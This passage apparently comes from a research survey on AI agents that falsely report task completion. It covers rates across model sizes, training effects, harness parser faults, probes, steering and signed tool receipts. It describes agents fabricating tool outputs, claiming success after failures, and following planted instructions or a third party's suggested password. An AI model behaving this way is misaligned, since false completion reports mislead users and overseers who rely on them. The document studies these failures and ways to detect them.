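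Failures that come with no error signal are harder to train for. Yang, Song and colleagues inserted plausible false values into web search results and tested three models of about 20 to 31 billion parameters, which repeated the values 67% to 83% of the time. DPO lowered these rates by only 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points, and GRPO with a reward for correct answers raised them in two of the three models. Models sometimes detect a false value but rarely report it. In a related test with a code-running tool, a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 87.9% of the runs where it passed on a false result. Across all 14 models in the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value included a warning to the user. The GRPO reward did not cover such warnings, so it gave the models no direct incentive to include them.

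Rewarding truthful reports requires a claim that software can check. The required status line that Sethi and Kenzhebayev tested as a prompt could serve as a training target, with the reward depending on whether the line matches the end state. For the bookkeeping agent, the grader would compare the reported status ("sent", "failed" or "not attempted") with the contents of the sent folder. If only 5% of false claims got past that check, any penalty above about 0.05 would make honest reports score higher on average than false ones.

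## Would a larger model make fewer false claims?

In most tests, larger models make fewer false claims, mainly because they fail less often and so have fewer failures to misreport. There is weaker evidence that they report their failures more honestly. Much of the recent improvement in leading models seems to come from training rather than size.

### Three effects of size

A larger model may complete more tasks, notice more of its failures, and admit more of the failures it notices. Suppose a model fails in a share f of its runs and notices a share n of those failures. If it claims success after a share u of the unnoticed failures and a share h of the noticed ones, then:

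false claims per run = f × [ (1 − n) × u + n × h ]

A larger model can make fewer false claims per run even if a larger share of its failures end in one. Suppose a small model fails to send 40 of 100 invoices. Twenty of these failures return an error, and the model admits them. The other 20 give no sign of failure, and the model reports those invoices as sent. A larger model sends 90 of the invoices, including all 20 that had returned errors. The remaining ten still fail without an error, and it reports them as sent. The larger model makes ten false claims instead of 20, but it misreports all of its failures instead of half.

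Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models on 618 AppWorld tasks and recorded how often a failed run ended with a claim of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra failed 182 of every 1,000 runs and claimed success in 45% of those, or 82 false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, failed 75 of every 1,000 and claimed success in 71% of those, or 53 false claims. Sol made fewer false claims overall because it failed less often, but each failure was more likely to end in one. The figures don't show whether Sol detected fewer of its failures or reported fewer of those it detected.

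### Larger models fail less often

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, from 3 to 671 billion parameters, in simulated workplaces described in text. Some instructions specify the whole action, such as putting a particular cup on a particular table. Others require the agent to work out what else is needed, such as finding and picking up a cleaning tool before cleaning a table, or getting another agent's help to move something too heavy for one.

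All but the three smallest models completed 85.2% to 96.6% of the direct commands, but only 28.6% to 53.0% of the hardest tasks, which combine several hidden requirements. The table compares this gap across three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last row gives results for the smallest model after fine-tuning on the largest model's successful runs.

| Model | Direct command | Needs a tool | Needs a partner | Combined |
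|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 15.4% | 13.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.7% | 56.4% | 65.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 45.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

The 3B model has almost no gap between direct commands and combined tasks because it fails at nearly everything. The gap grows from 39 percentage points at 7B to 61 at 72B because the larger model improves most on the easy tasks. The relative gap between direct commands and tool tasks shrinks, though. The 7B model does 38% as well on tool tasks as on direct commands, and the 72B model does 63% as well.

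After fine-tuning, the 3B model outperformed a 7B model that had not been fine-tuned on direct commands and tool tasks, but it barely improved at recognising when a task needs a partner. Extra information also partly made up for a model's smaller size. When the researchers showed the 72B model the complete state of the workplace, its success on tool tasks rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, close to the best models' scores, but its success on partner tasks fell from 65.4% to 42.5%.

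*GroundAct* measures whether the agent did the task, not what it said afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues describe weaker models that try to lift a cable spool that is too heavy, try again after an explicit error, and then declare the task done, but don't count such false claims. Their results are therefore evidence that larger models fail less often, but provide little evidence about the other two effects.

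Size also helps on long tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Per step, the 8B model made one type of error at 8.3 times the rate of the 14B model and 28 times the rate of the 32B model, although the 14B and 32B models did not differ reliably. Small differences add up over many steps. A model with a 1% chance of error per step completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time, while one with a 0.12% chance does so about 94% of the time. But the ability to keep a running count did not improve steadily with size. The 4B model lost count in 14 of 20 runs, the 8B and 14B models never did, and the 32B model did in two.

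### Do they notice and admit more failures?

In Soni's test of conflicting tool results, the larger model in each family ignored the results less often, which suggests that larger models are more likely to use what a tool returns. Lia and Dipta's test was closer to measuring whether a model detects a failed action. In one version of their tasks, when the agent tried to change a record, it received a server error that did not say whether the change had gone through. The agent should check the record before trying again, or it may pay someone twice. With this error, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 48.0% to 28.9%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 96.6% to 96.2%. Success rates generally fell less for more capable models, but Sol's fell from 92.5% to 79.1%, while the less capable Terra's fell from 81.8% to 73.9%.

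When models fail to locate an error in a scientific answer, large ones appear to pick unrelated words almost as often as small ones. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, took 1,001 science answers from Reddit and changed a term or reversed a statement in each, for example replacing "DNA" with "RNA". Models had to judge whether an answer contained an error and point to it. When they pointed to the wrong place, the words they picked were unrelated to the real error 67% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 61% at 70 billion. The researchers conclude that scaling alone does not solve the problem.

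That comparison mixes two model families, since the 67% comes from Gemma 3 and the 61% from Llama. The share fell from 67% at 1B to 52% at 27B within Gemma 3, but only from 64% at 1B to 61% at 70B within Llama. These percentages are shares of the wrong picks, and larger models made fewer wrong picks in some of the tests. Gemma 3's accuracy at judging whether an answer contained an error rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 71%.

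The task is also very different from reporting an action. The models had no tools and had taken no actions, and they needed to know some science to find an error. An agent reporting whether it emailed Ana's invoice needs only to read the mail tool's reply. *ReFACT* is better evidence about using a language model to check another's answers than about whether an agent will misreport its own work.

Lia and Dipta's results are more direct evidence about honesty after a failure. The table shows ten of their models. The last two columns give each model's failure rate multiplied by its share of false claims, first in the ordinary tasks and then with four complications added: the ambiguous server error, a message from someone the user knows asking for a change to the task, instructions planted in a record, and a request to change something in an unrelated app.

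| Model | Failed runs | Failures claimed as success | False claims, all runs | False claims, all runs, with complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.0% | 98% | 51% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.2% | 95% | 57% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 66.9% | 97% | 65% | 82% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51.1% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4% | 65% | 13% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.2% | 45% | 8% | 49% |
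| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 71% | 5% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.9% | 94% | 16% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.6% | 85% | 6% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.4% | 62% | 2% | 36% |

In the ordinary tasks, Fable 5.1 made about one false claim for every 24 that Qwen3.5-27B made, mostly because it failed less often. Its failure rate was about 15 times lower, while it made only about a third fewer false claims per failure.

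The complications removed much of the advantage. When a user asked for one new Venmo password and a friend emailed to suggest another, many agents set the one the friend suggested and told the user that the task had succeeded. The last column probably includes some agents that did the wrong thing but accurately reported what they had done. Lia and Dipta left out models that solved fewer than 30% of the ordinary tasks, so the table doesn't cover most models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

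### Size or training?

A small open model and a large commercial one differ in family, training and usually settings, as well as size. The three Qwen3.5 models above are more closely matched, and the one with the most parameters did worst. That model uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token (the "A10B" in its name), whereas the 27B model uses all of them. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide, and because the models differ in design, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

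Other comparisons within a model family also give mixed results. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Qwen3-32B with reasoning off invented missing tools slightly more often than Qwen3-8B. Models of nearly the same size can also behave very differently. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found fabricated tool use in none of Qwen2.5-7B's failed runs but in 42.5% of those of Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Advani's false-success shares for large models also varied, from 13% to 79%.

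Developers' own reports from September 2026 suggest that training affects how often models make false claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to induce a model to misrepresent its work, including by falsely reporting completed actions. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work nearly eight times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. In another test, where the model had to report that the search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

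OpenAI doesn't disclose the models' sizes, so GPT-6 Sol could be larger than its predecessor. But it was not clearly more capable in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and it scored slightly lower on a test of debugging research code. Since it became much more honest without becoming generally more capable, the change probably came from its training. In the card, OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, to changes in the training data and in the grading of replies during reinforcement learning.

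Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports a similar trend. Anthropic used a classifier to search training runs for clear cases where the model's final account contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate of such cases was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a cheaper tier than Opus 4.6, had a rate of 0.46%, so moving up a tier within that generation did not lower the rate.

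The 0.18% is a share of all training runs and counts only clear-cut contradictions, so it does not conflict with the 62% in the table, which is a share of the few runs in which Fable 5.1 failed. A separate Anthropic audit, in which one Claude model probed another in simulated scenarios, also found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models.

### Is it worth replacing the model?

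The strongest reason to switch to a larger model is that it completes more of the work. Making a small model admit failure still leaves Ana without her invoice. Some abilities are also hard to add by training. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-3B's success on partner tasks to only 5.5%, while the 72B model achieved 65.4% without fine-tuning.

A larger model can be worth its price when the small model often makes false claims. *Behold Mythos!* gives the price of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so a run might use 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, which would cost $1.25. If Fable 5.1 costs the same, replacing Qwen3.5-27B on the AppWorld tasks would cost $1,250 per 1,000 runs and avoid about 490 false claims, or roughly $2.60 for each. Correcting a missed payment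 could easily cost more. But if a small model makes only 20 false claims per 1,000 runs, even a perfect replacement would cost over $60 for each one avoided.

The best argument against switching is that the larger model still needs checking. When Fable 5.1 fails, it usually claims success, and in Smyth and colleagues' file-review test, Fable 5 misreported incomplete reviews as often as Qwen3.8-27B did. Rare false claims may also be harder for people to catch than frequent ones. Assuming successful runs also end in claims of success, about half of Qwen3.5-27B's success messages on AppWorld were false, compared with about one in 50 for Fable 5.1. Users would soon learn to check Qwen3.5-27B's messages, but few would keep checking Fable 5.1's.

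Switching may also be impossible for a clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company. The clinic could run a larger open model on its own computers, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs about 244 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, compared with 54 for the 27B model. The larger model also made more false claims in Lia and Dipta's test.

Some failures of small models also have simpler causes than a lack of capacity. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested local models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses. In two of the harnesses, the smallest model had runs that produced no files, most of them because it wrote a folder path without quotation marks and the computer rejected the command. A larger model might have added the quotation marks, but a few lines of code in the harness could also add them.

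## Can a different design of the network or the software around it prevent false claims?

A small change to the harness, the software around the model, can determine whether an agent's action runs. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, which traced many invented results to a fault in how the harness read the model's replies. Fixing such faults would remove some causes of false claims without changing the model. Redesigning the network might also help, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether a new design reduces false completion claims.

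### How a harness can skip an action

Gurram gave 13 agents simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Most of these tools always return the same output for the same request, so a program can work out what a correct run should have received. Gurram's program, the validator, passes a run only if it meets four conditions:

- The agent made every tool call that the task needed.
- The calls ran with the right arguments.
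- The records changed in the required way and no other.
- The answer contains the required values and states none that the correct tool outputs or the request do not support.

An older scoring method looked for matching words instead. The benchmark's reference answers only describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer that mentioned Mumbai could pass whatever temperature it gave. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by word matching and 5.6% with the validator, and the model had run no tool in 94% of them. Human annotators who saw only the task descriptions were also misled. The validator disagreed with the majority of three annotators in 18 cases, and the recomputed tool outputs supported the validator in 16 of these and the annotators in none. The first two versions of the preprint relied on word-matching scores, and Gurram has since withdrawn several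 of their claims.

Gurram then counted fabricated runs, in which the agent received no tool output but reported an action or result that needed a tool. This count includes invented values as well as false claims of completed actions. The table covers 200 runs for each of the four small models.

| Model | Runs with no tool call | Fabricated, by a fixed rule | Fabricated, by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
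| Hermes 3 (8B) | 63.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule rarely flags an honest answer but misses about a third of the cases that the judge finds, so its figures are minimums.

In the commercial models, the main cause was the parser fault described earlier. The parser, the part of the harness that reads the reply, accepts a final answer and skips the action written before it. With Ana's invoice, the model would write an action line for the mail tool. Nothing makes it stop there, so it would continue to "Final Answer: I have emailed the invoice to Ana," and the mail tool would never receive the request. The same fault probably explains many of the small models' runs too, but Gurram had no step-by-step logs for those.

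The parser made fabrication possible for both models, but the rate differed between them. Qwen2.5-3B made no call in 60 runs, and the judge found fabrication in 16 of them (27%). Qwen2.5-14B made no call in 78 runs, and the judge found fabrication in 52 of them (67%).

Native function calling, which uses the call format the model learned in training, raised the share of Qwen2.5-14B's runs with tool calls from 61% to 93.5%. This shows that the previous interface was suppressing many calls. Gurram reports no fabrication rate for the native interface, so it is unclear how much fabrication fell. If the model still fabricated in two thirds of its runs without a call, the fabrication rate measured by the judge would drop from 26% to about 4%. But the extra calls would also give the model new chances to misreport an error or a result.

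Other agents have shown similar behaviour. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that sometimes wrote the rest of an episode in one reply, including made-up responses from the website. In one case, it submitted an answer on its first step, before it had seen any data. *AgentAM* (2026) tested an assistant for laser-based metal printing with its tools disconnected. The assistant never said it had no access to them. In 80.4% of 725 runs, it wrote a tool call as ordinary text, and in 17.5% it also invented the tool's result and reported the values as real.

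### Three changes to the harness

Gurram recommends using native function calling, stopping the model after an action, or rejecting a final answer that follows an action the harness has not run. Gurram did not test these fixes. They lead to three design changes, and the last goes further than Gurram's proposals.

The first method is to stop generation after a tool call. A developer can set a *stop sequence*, which is text that ends the model's output when the model generates it. Gurram's harness used ReAct, a common format in which the word "Observation" marks the place for a tool's result. Stopping at that word prevents the model from writing the result itself. In *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025), however, Mixtral stopped at "Observation" but LLaMA3 models continued past it, probably because they divide text into tokens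 differently. The developers had to switch stop sequences depending on the model. *WebFovea* instead lets the model finish and keeps only its first thought and action. This needs no stop sequence, but the model generates text that is then discarded, which could include a valid second action.

The software around the model, called the harness, can also refuse a final answer while a tool call is pending. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives rules for this that software can test. Every call must have exactly one result, which the harness matches to the call by an identifier. If the user presses Stop before a call starts, the harness must still supply a result, such as "not run". The identifier matters when calls overlap. Suppose an agent starts an email to Ana and then one to Ben, and Ben's succeeds before Ana's fails. A harness that assigned results in the order the calls started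 would mark Ana's email as sent.

Joshi also describes a finishing tool, which the agent has to call to end its turn. The tool can check for unfinished work before it lets the turn end. This adds a step and some new ways to fail. The model may write "I'll send it now" beside the finishing call, and the harness may treat that sentence as the final message and stop too early. The developer also needs to set a time limit, or a call that never returns could keep the agent waiting forever.

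These rules are easy to break. Joshi checked a harness of his own against a 30-item list: 11 items held, 14 did not, and five were not tested. In one failure, the connection to the model closed without a stop reason, and the harness displayed and stored the cut-off reply as complete. Joshi also warns of harnesses that handle an error internally and then record the turn as "completed", in which case the false claim comes from the software itself.

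The third change is to have the harness write the confirmation. When the mail tool returns a result, the harness fills in a fixed sentence, such as "Invoice 114 sent to Ana Silva at 14:02." If there is no record of a sent email, it writes "No email sent." The model can still explain what it did, but the user gets the status from the record. Every type of action needs its own template, and the replies are stiff, especially after a task with dozens of steps. The model can also still write "I have emailed Ana" elsewhere in its message, unless the harness restricts what it can say about actions. Neither Gurram nor Joshi tested such confirmations.

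The table applies these changes to the four faults in the invoice example. It lists what each change should prevent by design, not measured effects.

| Change | No call | Failed call | Misstated result | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after a call | Only if the model wrote a call | No | No | No |
| No answer while a call is pending | Only if the model wrote a call | No | No | No |
| Confirmation from the record | Yes | If the tool reports the failure | Yes | No |

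Stopping and waiting ensure that the model receives a result before it replies, but not that it reports the result correctly. They also don't help when the model writes "I have emailed the invoice" without attempting a call. The harness could require a call, as Sethi and Kenzhebayev's did, but then the agent would call a tool even when the user had only asked a question.

None of these changes prevents an email from going to the wrong Ana. The harness would accurately confirm that it had sent the invoice to Ana Silva, and the user would have to notice the surname. Gurram's results suggest that agents often miss such mistakes. After a model wrote its first tool call, Gurram's software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as another city or patient. A format check could not have caught the change, because the new argument was correctly formatted. In 376 pairs of runs where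 the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong results rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. All seven models in this test were commercial.

A better harness can also leave models with fewer failures to misreport. Gurram's original prompt named the tools without listing their arguments, so models had to guess them, for example writing "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". Listing the arguments raised GPT-4o mini's score on ordinary tasks from 28.2% to 54.5%.

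### Can the network's activations reveal a mistake?

As a model writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a tool call is wrong. The harness could then stop a call flagged as wrong before it runs. The probe adds an output to the network but doesn't change its weights.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, using calls to calculators for finance, health and shopping. They labelled a call wrong if its tool or arguments differed from a reference, and trained a separate classifier on each model's last-layer activations. The last column shows the accuracy a classifier would get by labelling every call correct.

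| Model | Wrong calls caught | Flags that were right | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7B) | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |

The classifier did detect wrong calls, but even at its best it missed about four in ten, and two thirds of its flags on the Qwen model were false alarms. Healy and colleagues also ran each request three times and compared the calls. This was more accurate overall for all three models, but it takes several times the computation.

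They count skipping the tool and inventing its output as one kind of error, but they don't report results for it separately. The classifier also takes its input from the words of the tool call, so it is unclear how it would handle a reply without one.

A larger study, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger signal. It ran 18 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 tool-calling questions each, and analysed the models that made correct calls more than 80% of the time. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and the average was about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for those of about 8 billion. Probes worked best in the middle and later layers, so Healy and colleagues' probes may have been less accurate because they used the last layer. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others. They could detect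 plausible but wrong values, which might not be recognisable as errors in ordinary logs. Of the errors studied, these are the closest to an invoice addressed to the wrong Ana.

Even so, false alarms would make such a probe hard to use on a small model. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes for models of about 8 billion parameters also wrongly flagged 50% to 60% of correct ones. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and 150 are wrong, the probe would catch 135 of them but also interrupt about 470 correct calls. At 70 billion parameters, the probes flagged about 34% of correct calls at the same catch rate.

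Entropy, a much simpler signal, may work as well as probes. It measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means the model was unsure as it wrote the tool call. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared the two. On ordinary tasks, entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.62 for the probe. For Qwen2.5-14B and a 9-billion-parameter GLM model, entropy was ahead by only 0.04 and 0.02. None of these gaps was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the probes showed no advantage. The comparison left out steps where the model should have called a tool but did not, because there was no call to measure.

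All three studies look for wrong calls. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying false reports. It tested large models on AppWorld tasks with added pressures, such as a broken file or a limit on searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An LLM judge compared such reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The researchers then fed Gemini transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations.

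The probe for explicit false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, based on 37 runs with such a claim and 295 without. It caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the study averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate would interrupt about 28% of honest 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate about 56%.

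GLM-4.7-Flash was processing Gemini's transcript, so its activations can't show whether Gemini internally represented its own claim as false. The probe works more like an LLM judge whose verdict is read from its activations instead of its written output.

### Steering the network

A developer can also change what a model does by *steering* it, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations while it writes to push it towards one kind of behaviour. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions where they needed a tool but had not called one. Steering could make the models call the tool, and steering the opposite way could suppress unnecessary calls. This might help an agent that says it sent an email without calling the mail tool, but the tests used arithmetic and factual questions.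 *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) points out that the steering methods it surveys have been evaluated only on simple choices, such as whether to call a tool or which of two tools to pick.

Yang, Song and colleagues, whose DPO training barely reduced the repetition of false search results, also tried steering. They tested it on three models of about 20 to 31 billion parameters, using a code-running tool that returned corrupted output. Steering generally made the models accept fewer corrupted results but did little to improve their accuracy. At the strongest setting, all three became less accurate even when the tool was right. An office agent steered too strongly might similarly reject genuine confirmations.

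### Separate channels inside the network

An ordinary language model reads the user's words, the tools' results and its own replies as one sequence of text. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why this can mislead a model about its own actions. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize, and a model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without knowing. It picks box 1 at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it:

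P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

The model is now certain it will find the prize, although the choice revealed nothing. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(·), which carries no information about earlier causes:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = 1/2

The model should learn about the boxes only from what it finds after opening one. An agent that guesses Ana's address could make the same mistake if its training examples came from people who had looked the address up, because it could treat its own guess as evidence that the address is right. This theory is about sequence models in general, and Ortega and colleagues did not test it on agents with office tools. Still, it fits Wang and Leong's finding that small agents formed a strong expectation about an action's result as soon as they had chosen the action.

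A network that kept its own words separate from outside evidence might avoid this error. The closest existing design is in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gives each role, such as user, model and private thinking, its own stream of tokens. At each step, the model can write one token in every output stream, while outside software fills the input streams. A learned marker identifies each token's stream, and each token can draw only on tokens from earlier steps. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters to use this format, so the design keeps most of the original weights.

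On one benchmark, malicious instructions hidden in the input succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 76.0% of the time with a single stream and 42.2% with separate streams. On another, where the attacker tries to extract a secret, the rate fell only from 97.6% to 96.2%. Private streams also exposed more of what the models left out of their answers. In everyday scenarios that contained a relevant concern, the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned it privately but not in its answer 42% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary version. If an agent noted privately that an email had failed but left this out of its reply, a monitor might catch the omission before the user saw the reply.

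*ASIDE* (2025) makes a smaller change. It rotates the numbers that represent each token of outside data by a fixed amount, so that later layers can distinguish data from instructions. A developer could mark tool results in a similar way, but *ASIDE* was not designed to improve reports of completed actions.

Neither design has a channel or memory reserved for actions that really ran, and there appears to be no published test of such a feature on false completion claims. The harness would have to supply the entries, since the network has no access to whether the mail server sent the invoice. The harness could also give the same entries to an ordinary model as text, so a special channel would be worth the retraining only if it made the network use them more reliably.

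## Can checking the output stop false claims?

A harness that records every action can compare the model's reply with that record before the user reads it. Such checks catch most claims about tool calls that never ran, at least in tests where researchers inserted the errors themselves. But a check does not change the model, which still writes false claims as often as before. Suppose the bookkeeping agent wrongly reports 100 invoices as sent, and a check catches 90 of the false reports. The user reads ten false claims instead of 100, but all 100 invoices are still unsent.

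### What should the harness do with a false claim?

The harness can block the reply, correct it or send it back to the model. Only sending it back gives the agent another chance to do the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, on command-line tasks. When a user message rejected the agent's claim to be finished, the agent typically took 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. An automated request to inspect the changes led to only four to six more steps. These figures show that agents resume work after a rejection, but not that the extra work was necessary or correct. If the check rejects a true claim, the agent might send Ana a second invoice.

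Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It sends the agent corrective instructions instead of blocking its answer, so the agent can recover from a false alarm.

Removing unsupported claims doesn't necessarily improve the work as a whole. *REPORT-OPS* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on high-performance computers. A rule-based evidence check made the system's claims much better supported, but it made no statistically significant difference to the share of reports that passed overall, which was 68.6% with the check and 70.4% without it.

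Some false claims can be detected without judgement. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a gateway between the agent and simulated business software blocked every call that might change data, and in most tasks it returned an error. Even so, the models' most common violation was telling the user or a customer that the change had gone through. The gateway logged every blocked call, so a program could have caught these claims by checking the log.

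### How signed receipts work

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NABAOS that looks up the claims in a reply in this way:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with a number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as a sender or a price. It also records a *hash* of the input and of the output, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
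3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt number. An added instruction tells it to label each factual claim by type, such as a direct result or an inference, and to name the supporting receipt.
5. The harness looks up each receipt the model named, verifies its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.
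6. The user sees the reply with a trust label, ranging from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

The signature is the result of a standard function, HMAC-SHA256:

signature = HMAC(receipt number, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

Nobody can feasibly compute the right signature without the key, so the model cannot forge a receipt. But the formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, so someone with access to the receipts could alter those fields unnoticed. A careful developer would include them in the formula or recompute them from the stored output.

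The table shows how this would work for the claim "I have emailed the invoice to Ana."

| What happened | What the model cites | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| No call to the mail tool | Receipt 52, which does not exist | Flagged as fabricated |
| The tool saved the email to drafts | Receipt 52, status "draft" | Flagged because the status conflicts with the claim |
| No call to the mail tool | Nothing | Flagged as ungrounded |
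| The tool sent the email | Nothing | Flagged as ungrounded, although the claim is true |
| The tool sent the email to the wrong Ana | Receipt 52, status "sent" | Passes, unless the software also checks which Ana the user meant |

The software would miss the draft if the developer had not told it to extract the email's status, since each tool needs its own list of facts. The true claim without a citation is a bigger problem for small models. NABAOS treats a reply without labels as entirely ungrounded, and open models followed the labelling instruction only about 85% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude. Roughly 15% of an open model's replies would therefore carry a warning whether or not they were true. The harness could avoid many of these warnings by searching the receipts for a matching email itself.

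Basu tested NABAOS on 1,200 replies with an error and 600 without, in four languages. It detected 94.2% of fabricated tool calls and 91% of errors overall. It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. The 91% figure does not quite match the detailed results, which average 87% across six equally common error types.

More importantly, Basu inserted all the errors artificially. He created each fabricated call by adding a nonexistent call number to an otherwise correct reply, and the software works by looking up those numbers. A real agent that falsely claims to have emailed Ana may give no number to look up. The 94.2% therefore doesn't measure what share of naturally occurring false completion claims the system would catch.

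Even if the rates held in practice, the value of a warning would depend on how often the model makes false claims. If 100 of 1,000 replies contained one, the system would catch 91 and wrongly flag 36 of the 900 honest replies. If only ten did, it would catch nine and wrongly flag about 40 honest replies, so users might learn to ignore the warnings.

### Tying a claim to its evidence

An agent can also cite a genuine receipt for the wrong claim. For example, it might email Ana's May invoice but not her June invoice, then cite the May receipt for both. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim more tightly to its evidence. Its receipt records the claim's exact position in the reply, the exact passage meant to support it, the steps the agent had taken and the version of the source. A single hash covers all of these, so it no longer matches if the receipt is moved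 to another claim or run.

The software caught 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate substitutions, such as evidence swapped between claims or runs, and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. Keeping a citation and a separate log caught only 18% of the cases where a claim had been moved. Adding a shared run number to both raised this to 23%.

These results show that the software can detect mismatched records, but a correctly matched passage may still not support the claim. Hu and colleagues' simplest test of support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. It would accept "invoice emailed to Ana" even if the passage said "invoice not emailed to Ana: address rejected". When the researchers wrote 16 misleading claims to exploit this weakness, all 16 passed.

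A stricter test looks for contradictions and for conflicting names and numbers. On 384 pairs of claims and passages labelled by people, it accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims, while word matching accepted 32.3%. But these experiments mostly concerned answers drawn from documents, so they give little evidence of how well the method would work for reports of sent emails or issued refunds.

### When the error message is wrong

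Sometimes an action succeeds even though the agent receives an error. A mail server might send Ana's invoice but lose its connection before confirming that it was sent. The agent may then report a failure that did not happen, or send the invoice again. Comparing the reply with the tool's output would not help, because the tool returned an error.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (August 2026) describes a *verify-before-retry wrapper*, which is code around the tool that responds to an unclear result by waiting and then checking for the intended change. If the change is there, the wrapper reports success. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. If the change is missing, it repeats the call with the same *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.

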